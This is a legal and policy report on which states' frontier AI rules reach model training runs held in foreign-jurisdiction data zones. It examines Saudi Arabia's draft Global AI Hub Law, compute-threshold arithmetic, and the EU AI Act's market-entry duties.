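# Which states' frontier AI rules reach training runs in foreign-jurisdiction data zones

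## Background: how a training run comes under a state's law

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The home country of the company that orders the run, the country where the computers are located and the country whose law applies to them can all be different. Suppose a US developer spends two months training a model on 35,000 rented chips in a data centre outside Riyadh, where Saudi Arabia has agreed with Singapore that Singaporean law applies. American, Saudi and Singaporean officials each have some reason to care about the run, and so do EU officials if the developer means to sell the model in Europe. Which of their rules on frontier AI, if any, does the developer have to follow?

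The Singaporean agreement is invented, but Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that would allow it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes a consultation draft with three types of "hub" (Private, Extended and Virtual), each of which would let some foreign law apply in a data centre on Saudi soil. The Riyadh cluster would be an Extended Hub. A hub can also be a marked-off part of a building, as the law firm CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* points out, so two neighbouring rows of machines could be subject to different legal systems. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft when CMS compiled its *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. In this report, a "zone" is a data centre, or part of one, in any country, where a state other than the territorial state has agreed authority.

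The commercial arrangement in the example already has a close parallel. The Saudi state-backed company Humain has named the US developer xAI as the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*.

Six parties matter in a training run. The developer decides what to train and holds the resulting weights. It may have a parent company, often in another country, that pays for the run and can give the developer orders. The data-centre operator controls the machines and keeps the logs of who used them. The chip exporter, either the manufacturer or a reseller, shipped the processors and generally needed US government permission first if they were advanced US chips. The other two parties are the governments of the host state, where the zone is located, and the guest state, whose law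 the host has agreed to admit. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a developer builds and runs its own data centre. The roles are still worth distinguishing because a government with no legal authority over the developer may have it over the parent or the exporter.

### How much computation a run takes

Most frontier AI rules sort models by the amount of arithmetic that went into training them. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. During training a model makes predictions about a batch of data, measures its errors and adjusts its weights, and it repeats this until the data or the budget runs out. For a large language model of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the total is roughly

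C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to about 10^25 FLOP. One with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens comes to about 10^26.

The rules use three main thresholds for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lowest, at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will normally treat a model above this threshold as a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is low enough that a model with about a billion parameters and a large dataset can reach it, and The Stack's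 *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 such models by mid-2025. At 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties. US state laws on frontier models use 10^26 FLOP, as did a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The department said at the time that all or virtually all models then in use fell below that threshold.

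How long would the Riyadh cluster take to reach these totals? The Commission gives a formula for working from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, U is the share of that peak the run achieves (its utilisation), and L is the running time in seconds.

The figure of 35,000 chips comes from an actual decision. In November 2025, in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. The peak speed takes some care. NVIDIA lists 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack of 72 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. That is 5 × 10^15 per chip, but the headline figure assumes "sparsity", a technique by which the chip skips over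 zeros in the data and which ordinary training seldom exploits. Without sparsity the figure halves to 2.5 × 10^15, and the cloud provider Verda gives the same number. With utilisation at 40%, the sum is:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

This comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 operations a day. At that rate, the cluster passes 10^23 operations in 48 minutes, 10^25 in a little over three days and 10^26 in 33 days. The developer's two-month booking is long enough to pass all three.

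The results vary considerably with cluster size. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a draft US export rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would reportedly have set thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s. On the same assumptions, the three sizes compare as follows.

| GB300 chips | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
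| 1,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 35,000 | 48 minutes | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 200,000 | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

These estimates assume that every chip works on the same run without interruption, which the authorisation does not guarantee. It capped purchases by total computing power, and the buyer may use other chips to reach that cap, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The 40% utilisation is also an assumption. The Commission's worked examples use 50%, which would reduce the times to 2.6 and 26 days. Number format has a larger effect, since a GB300 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would then pass 10^26 operations in about 17 days. Switching formats gives a developer no legal advantage, however, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision,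 and a given model needs about as many operations in either format.

The choice of number format could affect whether a rule applies if it measures the cluster instead of the model. The 2024 US proposal also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity. A cluster of 35,000 GB300s peaks at 8.75 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly under the threshold, and at 1.75 × 10^20 in 8-bit arithmetic, well over it. The proposal named no format, though "theoretical maximum" suggests the higher number.

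The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative computation. The European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities: pre-training (the long first phase on general data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. The count excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments. A developer's estimate may be off by up to 30%, which at the threshold is about one day of computation on the Riyadh cluster.

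Two of these counting rules bear directly on offshore runs. The first counts a model's training computation wherever it takes place, so a developer who pre-trains in Riyadh and fine-tunes in Texas must add the two together and cannot get under a threshold by splitting the run between countries. The second applies to distillation, in which a developer uses a large "parent" model to teach a smaller one. The computation that trained the parent need not count towards the smaller model's total. A company could in principle use 10^26 operations to train a parent that never leaves the zone and sell a distilled model whose own total is far lower, though it would have to count the operations the parent used to generate private training data.

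By 2026 the lower thresholds no longer applied only to frontier models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the figure. A serious training run on a cluster of the size that Washington authorised will therefore rarely fall outside the rules because it uses too little computation. Whether a rule applies depends much more on the run's connection with the state that made it.

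### Making rules and enforcing them

Under international law, a state's prescriptive jurisdiction is its authority to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad. Its enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel, search or seize, and this normally ends at the border.

The classic statement of the difference between prescribing law and enforcing it comes from the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected, and the two states took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. On enforcement, the Court held that unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But it gave states wide discretion to prescribe law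 for people and acts abroad, except where a specific rule forbids it, and found no rule against the Turkish prosecution.

Serdy (2026) says that the *Lotus* judgment now meets near-universal disapproval. A government drafting a frontier AI rule would therefore do better to rely on a ground that states commonly accept than on the Court's broad language about freedom. Four such grounds are relevant to AI training, and all four appear in the *Lotus* reasoning. The most basic is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its own soil. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The effects principle lets it regulate conduct abroad whose consequences are felt at home. This was Turkey's best argument, since the deaths occurred aboard a Turkish ship, which the Court treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. The protective principle covers acts abroad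 that threaten the state's safety. Standard lists also include universal jurisdiction, over crimes such as piracy, and jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, but neither has much bearing on a training run.

This gives the United States fairly wide authority to make rules for the Riyadh cluster, but much less power to enforce them there. Congress could require an American company to report a training run in Saudi Arabia, and a US court could fine the company at home if it failed to. But US officials could not enter the data centre and copy the logs without permission from Saudi Arabia, and perhaps Singapore.

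Singapore's position depends on the exception to the strict rule. The Court accepted that a state may exercise power on foreign territory where custom or a treaty permits it. An agreement between host and guest can give that permission. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Saudi draft requires a bilateral agreement before anyone can operate an Extended Hub. The agreement then determines what Singapore may do inside the building, beyond having its law apply there.

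### Four triggers

A state may have the legal power to regulate a training run without having used it. To use that power, its legislature has to choose a trigger, which is the fact that brings a developer or a model under the rule. Frontier AI rules use four triggers.

A rule triggered by market entry applies when someone offers the model to users in the state. The EU Act has this trigger. The European Commission says that a company placing a general-purpose model on the Union market may come under the Act's duties wherever the company is established. The trigger does not depend on where the model was trained. The usual justification is territory or effects, since the sale and its consequences both occur inside the Union.

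A second group of rules depends on the developer's nationality or on its status, such as its revenue or the size of the models it trains. The 2024 US proposal, for example, was based on nationality. It covered any entity organised under US law, "including foreign branches", so an American company could not have escaped it by moving its machines abroad.

Physical location is the oldest trigger and the easiest to understand. A state's rule applies because the computers are on its territory. Every training run meets this test somewhere. In a data zone, though, the host state has agreed to give up part of the authority that location would ordinarily give it, and the guest state has authority over a place outside its own territory.

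The last trigger is the origin of the hardware. US export rules attach conditions to advanced chips, and those conditions still apply once the chips are in a data centre abroad. This trigger fits the accepted grounds of jurisdiction least well, because it rests on neither nationality nor territory. The best US arguments for it are probably the protective principle and that buyers accept the conditions to get the chips.

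A single run can meet one of these tests and fail the rest. In a variant of the Riyadh example, the cluster uses chips outside the scope of US export rules and the developer keeps the finished model for its own engineers. The 2024 proposal would still have required the developer to report the run, because it is a US company. But the machines are not on US soil and carry no US export conditions, and the run does not meet the EU's trigger because the developer has not placed anything on the European market.

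The American parent could instead set up a subsidiary in Singapore to conduct the same run, with the same model, machines and 10^26 operations. The 2024 definition mentioned foreign branches, which are part of the same company, but not subsidiaries organised under foreign law. Nationality would then probably stop being a trigger too, unless the US citizens on the subsidiary's staff counted as conducting the run themselves, since the definition also covered individual citizens. Location would be the only trigger left, connecting the run to Saudi Arabia and, through the agreement, to Singapore.

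## Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law: whose law applies inside a hub

The draft law behind the Riyadh example contains no rules about AI models. CMS notes that "AI" appears only in the title, while the text refers to "advanced technologies". The articles cover who may host data and services in Saudi Arabia, and under which country's law. A developer who trains a model in a hub is therefore subject to frontier AI rules there only if the foreign law that applies in the hub contains them.

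The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates Saudi telecoms and data centres, published the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month. According to its announcement (CST, 2025), the Private Hub is intended for foreign governments, and the Extended and Virtual Hubs are intended for large AI and cloud companies that want to serve customers worldwide from Saudi Arabia.

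### Is the draft in force?

The draft Global AI Hub Law has probably not been enacted as of December 2026, though one Saudi ministry has begun to write as if it had. A CMS guide from May 2026 lists it as not enacted. Three months later, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) published an investor brochure, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). It offers all three hub types under "the new Global AI Hub Law" but cites no decree or approval date.

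A Saudi law needs the approval of the Council of Ministers and a royal decree. This one would then take effect 60 days after publication in the Official Gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. There appears to be no public report of any of these steps. The ministry is most likely advertising a law it expects to be enacted, although it may know of an unannounced approval. CST does not appear to have published a revised text either, so the April 2025 version is still the one to analyse.

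Saudi Arabia also does not seem to have signed a hub agreement with any other government. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, described the first agreements in December 2025 as still to come, and there seems to have been no announcement of one since. Even after the law is enacted, a Private or Extended Hub cannot exist without such an agreement. A Virtual Hub needs only Saudi approval, so the first hubs may well be Virtual.

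### The three types of hub

The draft law has two articles on each type of hub, then one on termination and one on the authority that would run the scheme (Yates, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025). The table combines Yates's account with summaries by CMS and Clyde & Co (*Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025).

| | Private Hub (Articles 3–4) | Extended Hub (Articles 5–6) | Virtual Hub (Articles 7–8) |
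|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The guest government only | An operator, for itself or its subscribers | A hosting company's customers |
| Who runs it | The guest government | The operator | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| What creates it | An agreement between the two states | An agreement between the two states and another with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state |
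| Whose law applies | The guest state's | The guest state's | The designated foreign state's, for customer content |
| Immunities | Similar to an embassy's | Unclear | None specified |

The Private Hub comes closest to the "data embassy" that commentators on the draft describe. The draft, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, promises "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack" and leaves their extent to the agreement between the two governments. Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, reads this as covering the inviolability of hosted data and legal immunity for appointed staff. A government could train a national model in such a hub, but a commercial developer could probably use it only as that government's contractor,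 because the hub is for the guest government's sole use.

Most private training runs would need one of the other types. Lawyers disagree about how open the Extended Hub is. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, describes it as hosting data for the guest country under outside management, which would leave little room for a commercial run. Clyde & Co says an operator may host for itself or for subscribers, which fits better with CST's statement that this type of hub is for major AI and cloud companies. If Clyde & Co is right, a developer could train its own model as the operator or rent machines from an operator as a subscriber. The Riyadh example assumes that the developer rents.

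The sources disagree even more about the Extended Hub's immunities. Singh calls them limited, while CMS finds that the draft hints at the same privileges as a Private Hub without clearly granting them. MCIT promises "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity" in its brochure. Yates's account is the most useful because it explains how the others could differ. According to Yates, the Private Hub provisions also apply to an Extended Hub unless the parties agree otherwise. On that reading, a privately run data center would have embassy-like protection by default, and the bilateral agreement could reduce it. This could greatly affect inspections and document demands, depending on the terms the two governments negotiate.

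In a Virtual Hub, a Saudi-incorporated company hosts customers from abroad without a guest state or treaty, and the law of a designated foreign state governs each customer's content. Customer content includes the software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer or its end users store, transmit or process in the hub. This definition does not mention model weights, but weights are data and training code is software, so every file in a training run would seem to qualify.

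### What Saudi Arabia keeps

Under Article 10, a Saudi "Competent Authority" that the Council of Ministers has yet to name would decide which foreign states, operators and service providers to admit. O'Connell notes that the authority would also keep a register of every hub, its foreign state and the agreements behind it. The Saudi government could use the register to see which state's law applied in each hub, but not what anyone was training there.

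Saudi officials could also enter a hub in an emergency. O'Connell gives fire and national emergencies as examples, and Singh adds floods and cybersecurity threats. An ongoing theft of model weights might count as an emergency, but concern that a half-trained model was becoming dangerously capable probably would not, unless the bilateral agreement treated it as one.

The draft gives Saudi authorities a wider power over Virtual Hubs. Pinsent Masons reports that they may "take action" under Saudi or international law if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". Because the clause covers harm to other states, a government with no legal authority over a training run in Riyadh could ask Saudi Arabia to stop it, for example on the ground that the model was for use in cyberattacks. Saudi Arabia could refuse, because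 the clause does not require it to act.

According to Yates, Saudi law still applies to operators outside an Extended Hub unless Saudi Arabia specifically exempts them. This affects training runs because much of the work takes place outside the building that holds the chips. If the developer's engineers start jobs and adjust settings from an office elsewhere in Riyadh, Saudi law governs the office while Singaporean law governs the machines.

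The last retained power is in Article 9, which lets the Council of Ministers or its delegate terminate an agreement or cancel an approval to protect Saudi safety, national security or sovereignty, or because diplomatic relations with the foreign state have ended. The hub's legal regime would then continue temporarily so that users could move their data. Pinsent Masons says this period is at least 120 days for hubs in general. Yates says the 120 days apply only to Virtual Hubs and that the bilateral agreement sets the period for the other two types. Reed Smith also distinguishes by hub type, so Yates's version is probably right.

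The Riyadh cluster could perform 3.6 × 10^26 operations in the 120-day period, enough for three complete training runs at the 10^26 threshold. The period is meant to let customers migrate, and Saudi Arabia might object to anyone using it to train a new model. But termination would not by itself immediately bring a run back under ordinary Saudi law.

### Three meanings of "the guest state's law applies"

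Lawyers summarising the draft tend to say that guest state law "applies" in a Private or Extended Hub. That could mean at least three things, each with different legal consequences for a training run.

The draft law could mean that the hub counts as the guest state's territory. Several descriptions support this reading. Reed Smith says that a Private Hub operates strictly under the guest country's law, and the draft defines a hub as a physical space with clear boundaries. MCIT adds in a footnote that "law enforcement jurisdiction follows the originating (guest) country". If so, Saudi Arabia would be making a large concession by consenting to the guest's enforcement jurisdiction as well as its prescriptive jurisdiction. If the hub counts as guest territory, any guest rule triggered by location would cover everyone who trains a model there, whatever their nationality.

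The comparison with embassies supports this reading less than it seems to. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, embassy premises are inviolable, but they remain part of the host's territory, and diplomats have a duty to respect the host's laws. "Diplomatic immunity" for a data centre would therefore restrict what Saudi officials could do there, but the site would remain Saudi territory.

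A narrower possibility is that the guest state's law governs only what the hub hosts. Clyde & Co says guest law will govern the "data and services" in the hub, on the terms of the bilateral agreement. For a training run, this would cover the training data, the code, the saved copies of the model and the rental of computing power. Guest rules on securing model weights would apply, as would rules requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. It is less clear whether duties on the developer itself would apply, such as publishing a safety plan or telling the government about a large run, because they regulate the conduct of a company that may have no presence in the guest state.

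On the narrowest reading, the guest state's law applies in the hub only to its own citizens and companies. The draft gives this reading little support for Extended Hubs. Singh says that the operator may be a local or a foreign company, and the guest state has to ensure that its operator complies with the applicable laws. A guest state such as Singapore could hardly guarantee a Saudi operator's compliance if its law did not apply to that operator. A state can also already regulate its own companies abroad, so on this reading the agreement would add almost no new rules and would only remove competing Saudi law.

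Suppose Singapore had two rules. One requires anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP in Singapore to notify the government. The other requires data-centre operators in Singapore to identify customers who rent enough chips for such a run. The developer in the Riyadh hub is American and the operator is Saudi.

| Meaning of "guest law applies" | Must the developer notify Singapore? | Must the operator identify the developer? |
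|---|---|---|
| The hub counts as guest territory | Yes | Yes |
| Guest law covers hosted data and services | Doubtful | Probably |
| Guest law covers guest nationals only | No | No |

Even the two "yes" answers depend on Singapore. Saudi Arabia can allow Singaporean law to apply in a building in Riyadh, but only Singapore's legislature and courts can decide whether a statute about training "in Singapore" covers the machines there. If the statute defines its territory in the usual way, Singapore may need to amend it before it covers training in the hub.

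Nils Rauer, a specialist in AI law at Pinsent Masons, suggests that a hub could let the EU's AI Act and data laws apply in Saudi Arabia without a complex implementation procedure. That may work for rules about handling data. But the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models depend on whether a model enters the EU market, and Saudi consent cannot determine whether a hub is part of that market.

For an Extended Hub, the data-and-services reading seems the best of the three. It fits the draft's emphasis on hosting and explains why Saudi Arabia keeps its law over operators elsewhere. It is also consistent with the draft's general proviso, reported by Pinsent Masons, that nothing in the law prejudices Saudi sovereignty. A Private Hub may be closer to the territorial reading in practice, because the guest government is the only user and holds most of the immunities. For either type of hub, one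 sentence in the bilateral agreement could settle the question, and a guest state that cares about frontier training would be wise to ask for it.

### If the guest state has no frontier law

A guest state may have data protection and cybersecurity acts but no rules on frontier models. In that case, the hub brings in no frontier rule under any of the three readings.

Nothing in the published accounts of the draft suggests that Saudi law would fill gaps in the foreign law. The draft replaces Saudi law with the foreign law as a whole, not only on the topics the foreign law covers. This is most explicit for Virtual Hubs, where the foreign state's courts and authorities have "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" over customer content. If that state has no rule on training runs, the developer may train as it likes, subject to Saudi Arabia's reserved power to act against harm.

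The guest's duty to supervise an Extended Hub would not necessarily ensure that models trained there are tested for dangerous capabilities. Operators must follow international standards and best practice, but in the summaries by Yates and Pinsent Masons these concern data protection, cybersecurity and data-centre services. An operator could meet all of these standards while a customer trained an untested model.

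The two governments could write conditions on frontier AI into their agreement, or the Competent Authority could require them before approving an operator. Saudi Arabia has a commercial reason not to insist on them. MCIT markets the hubs to investors as offering "customer-centric" regulations, and a developer who disliked one guest state's conditions could look for a hub with a less demanding guest. A guest state might want strict rules for the sake of its reputation, but the draft leaves that choice to the guest. Without any of these conditions, a developer in the hub could face frontier rules only through triggers unrelated to the hub.

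### How a subsidiary can change the law in a Virtual Hub

In a Virtual Hub, according to Pinsent Masons, the service provider designates a foreign legal system to govern the content it hosts. It may choose only a country that Saudi Arabia has approved and where the customer is domiciled or was incorporated. Two customers with identical machines in the same data hall could therefore have their content governed by different laws.

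Suppose the American developer rents the Riyadh cluster from a Saudi provider. If the parent company in Delaware signs the contract, and Saudi Arabia has approved the United States as a designated state, US law governs the training data and the weights. According to O'Connell, American courts and authorities could then order the provider to produce, disclose or preserve them, and Saudi authorities would help enforce a final order.

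If the developer instead sets up a subsidiary in Singapore to sign the contract, Singapore's law governs the content and Saudi Arabia has undertaken to enforce Singapore's orders, even though the engineers, chips and model are the same. American authorities lose their direct route to the provider. Incorporating a company is cheap and quick compared with building a data centre, so a large developer can choose almost freely among the states on the Saudi list.

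The United States can still regulate the Delaware parent company, and a US court may be able to order it to hand over records that it controls through its subsidiary. The subsidiary also does not affect rules triggered by the origin of the chips or by a later sale in Europe.

A developer might not even need a subsidiary, because customer content includes material belonging to the customer's end users. If a Singaporean cloud company rents the cluster and sublets it to the American developer, the customer is arguably the cloud company, and Singapore's law would then govern the developer's weights. The draft also uses both "domicile" and "incorporated", so a company incorporated in Singapore and managed from Texas might qualify under either country's law, and the provider would presumably designate whichever one the customer preferred.

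The list of approved states is the main limit on this kind of jurisdiction shopping. Saudi Arabia could refuse to approve states that have no frontier AI rules, or could approve a state for ordinary cloud storage but not for large training runs. The draft does not seem to require either.

Bahrain adopted a data embassy law well before the Saudi draft, in 2018 according to Computer Weekly. The law, Legislative Decree No. 56 on cloud services for foreign parties, closely resembles the Virtual Hub in placing foreign customers' content in a Bahraini data centre under the law and courts of the customers' home state. It has no counterpart to the Private Hub's embassy-like premises. A developer renting chips in Bahrain could therefore use a subsidiary in much the same way, and would face the same uncertainty over whether a law about customers' content covers training a model. The United Arab Emirates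 has relied on agreements with individual governments, an approach closer to the Saudi Private and Extended Hubs. Computer Weekly reports that it has data embassy agreements with France and Italy.

### Saudi rules that apply by location

If the developer rented the same chips in an ordinary Saudi data centre instead of the hub, Saudi law would apply because the machines are in Saudi Arabia, but that law contains little about frontier AI. CMS reports that the country has no AI-specific law and has not announced a formal process to enact one.

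More general Saudi laws could still affect which data the developer uses and how it protects its systems. The Personal Data Protection Law covers the collection, processing and transfer of personal data, which a training set gathered from the web will almost certainly contain. The National Cybersecurity Authority's controls apply to AI systems within the organisations it regulates. CST oversees cloud computing and data centres, so the operator needs to satisfy CST before the developer can rent computing capacity. These are not frontier AI rules, and the scale of the training run does not trigger them.

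The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) has issued a good deal of guidance on AI, most recently a National AI Risk Management Framework. Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, reported its introduction on 29 September 2026 and described it as a single method for companies and government agencies to identify, assess, treat and monitor AI risks. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), which listed the framework among instruments already issued by July, calls it non-binding, so a developer training a model in Riyadh does not have to follow it. According to CMS, SDAIA's earlier guidance also binds no one unless another law makes it enforceable.

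DGA Group expects binding rules to follow in time. If Saudi Arabia enacts a frontier AI law, the hubs will matter more than they do today. The law would apply to a training run in an ordinary Saudi data centre, but a developer in an Extended Hub could argue that the guest state's law applied instead. In a Virtual Hub, the answer might depend on whether the law regulated the service provider or its customer. Singh notes that the provider stays under Saudi regulation, so Saudi Arabia could require it to report large training runs even though a foreign law governed the customer's weights.

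## The EU AI Act: duties that begin with entry to the Union market

Under the Saudi draft, the law that governs a training run depends on the building where the chips are, whereas the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on where the model is offered. An American company that sells a model to Europeans has the same duties whether it trains the model outside Riyadh or in Toulouse. A company that trains a model in Toulouse and offers it only in Brazil does not come under these rules.

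### The chain of provisions

The current wording of Article 2(1)(a), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, whether they are based there or in a third country. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity. This includes supply without payment, so a free download can count.

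Article 3(63) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 51 classifies some general-purpose models as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models above 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk.

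Articles 53 and 55 set out the duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model has systemic risk must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. That last duty could extend to the Riyadh data centre, including a hub that no European official may enter, but only because the developer sells the model in Europe.

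None of these steps depends on where the training took place. Article 2(1)(c) applies to companies in third countries when the output of an AI system is used in the Union, but it covers only systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. A consultancy in Riyadh that runs the hub-trained model and sends the resulting reports to a client in Milan might have duties as the user of a system. The clause would not impose the duties in Articles 53 and 55 on the company that trained the model.

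### What counts as placing a model on the market

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines list ways of making a model available, including through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers), a public repository, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own machines, a website chatbot or a mobile app. The list also includes some purely internal use, which matters most for models that a developer never releases. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

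A developer that serves a customer in Lyon through an API or a chatbot has placed its model on the Union market, even if only text crosses the border and the weights stay permanently at the hub in Riyadh. Selling only a finished app does not avoid the duties either, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own product and offers that product in the Union.

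Openly releasing a model's weights free of charge can exempt its developer from some of the duties, but only if the model does not have systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, and a two-month run on the Riyadh cluster would far exceed that threshold.

The harder case is a model that reaches Europe through another company. Suppose the developer licenses its Riyadh model to an app company in Dubai, which builds an assistant around it and launches the assistant in Germany. The contract, the payment and the delivery of the weights all take place in the Gulf. Freshfields reports that the guidelines still generally treat the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the Dubai company becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

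| What the developer does with the Riyadh model | On the Union market? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells API access to a customer in Lyon | Yes | The developer |
| Launches its own chatbot in the EU | Yes | The developer |
| Licenses the model to a Dubai company that sells in Germany | Yes | The developer |
| Does the same, but clearly excludes the EU in the licence | Yes, once the Dubai company enters | The Dubai company, on the Commission's view |
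| Sells only in Saudi Arabia and Singapore | No | Nobody |

So one clause in a licence can move the Act's duties from the company that trained the model to one that has never seen the training data. The Dubai company would need technical documentation and a summary of the training content, but the records needed to prepare both are in Riyadh. Unless the licence gives it a right to those records, it probably cannot comply. The Commission could then keep the assistant off the German market, but would have no provider able to answer its questions about the training run.

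It is also doubtful whether the Act's text supports this transfer. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The Dubai company neither developed nor commissioned the model. A court that read the definition strictly might reject the Commission's exception and hold the developer responsible despite the licence. It might instead conclude that the model has no provider, which would be worse for the Commission.

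Under EU law, an importer of ordinary goods takes on some of the responsibility for a foreign manufacturer's product. The AI Act also has importer and distributor roles, but Freshfields notes in another guide that they exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. If the Commission cannot hold the developer or the Dubai company to the duties, it therefore cannot turn to an importer instead.

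Under the guidelines, a developer that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider if the additional training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the Riyadh cluster would pass that threshold in about eight hours. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer would then need to document only its changes and the new training data. As with any other model, these duties would apply only if someone supplied the modified model in the Union.

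### Duties that seem to begin before the trigger

Some of the Act's duties concern the start of a model's development, although entry to the market usually comes at the end. Providers of models with systemic risk must manage risks and security throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission treats as beginning with the first large pre-training run. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 threshold or of it becoming known that the model will meet it.

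The Riyadh cluster passes the threshold of 10^25 operations on the fourth day, and two weeks later the training run would have used about 5 × 10^25. But a developer that has booked all 35,000 chips for two months is planning to use roughly 1.8 × 10^26, eighteen times the threshold, and knows this when it signs the contract. Its notification could therefore be due before the run begins.

The wording of the Act suggests that neither duty binds a developer that has not yet offered the model in Europe. A developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until the model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a similar point in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Gori describes the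 Act as "product legislation" and sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

The best argument on the other side is Article 52's duty to notify once it becomes known that a model *will* pass the threshold. That duty would have little purpose if it began only at the sale, when most of the training is over. According to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know the total before training ends. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

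These positions are easier to reconcile if the duties depend on the developer's plans. A developer that does not intend to enter the Union market has nothing to notify, however large the run. One training a model for worldwide sale should expect the Commission to want early notice, and would be unwise to refuse. A court might later find that the duty had not yet begun, but notifying takes little effort, and the risks of a pre-training run are difficult to assess after it has finished.

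If a developer trains a model for the Gulf and decides four months later to sell it in Europe, counting the two-week notification period from the day training passed 10^25 FLOP would make the notification overdue before the developer had any reason to send it. It seems fairer to start the two weeks at the decision to enter the Union market, but that gives developers a reason to delay the decision, or at least delay recording it.

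There is less doubt that the duties cover further training of a model that Europeans already use. Freshfields reports that the Commission regards a model as the same model throughout its development, sale and use, unless another company significantly modifies it. If the developer sells a model in Europe and then fine-tunes it in Riyadh, the fine-tuning is a later stage of the same model's lifecycle, so the lifecycle duties apply during that run. If the developer instead pre-trains a new model from scratch on the same machines, it is again uncertain whether the duties apply during training, even if it plans to sell both models under one brand name.

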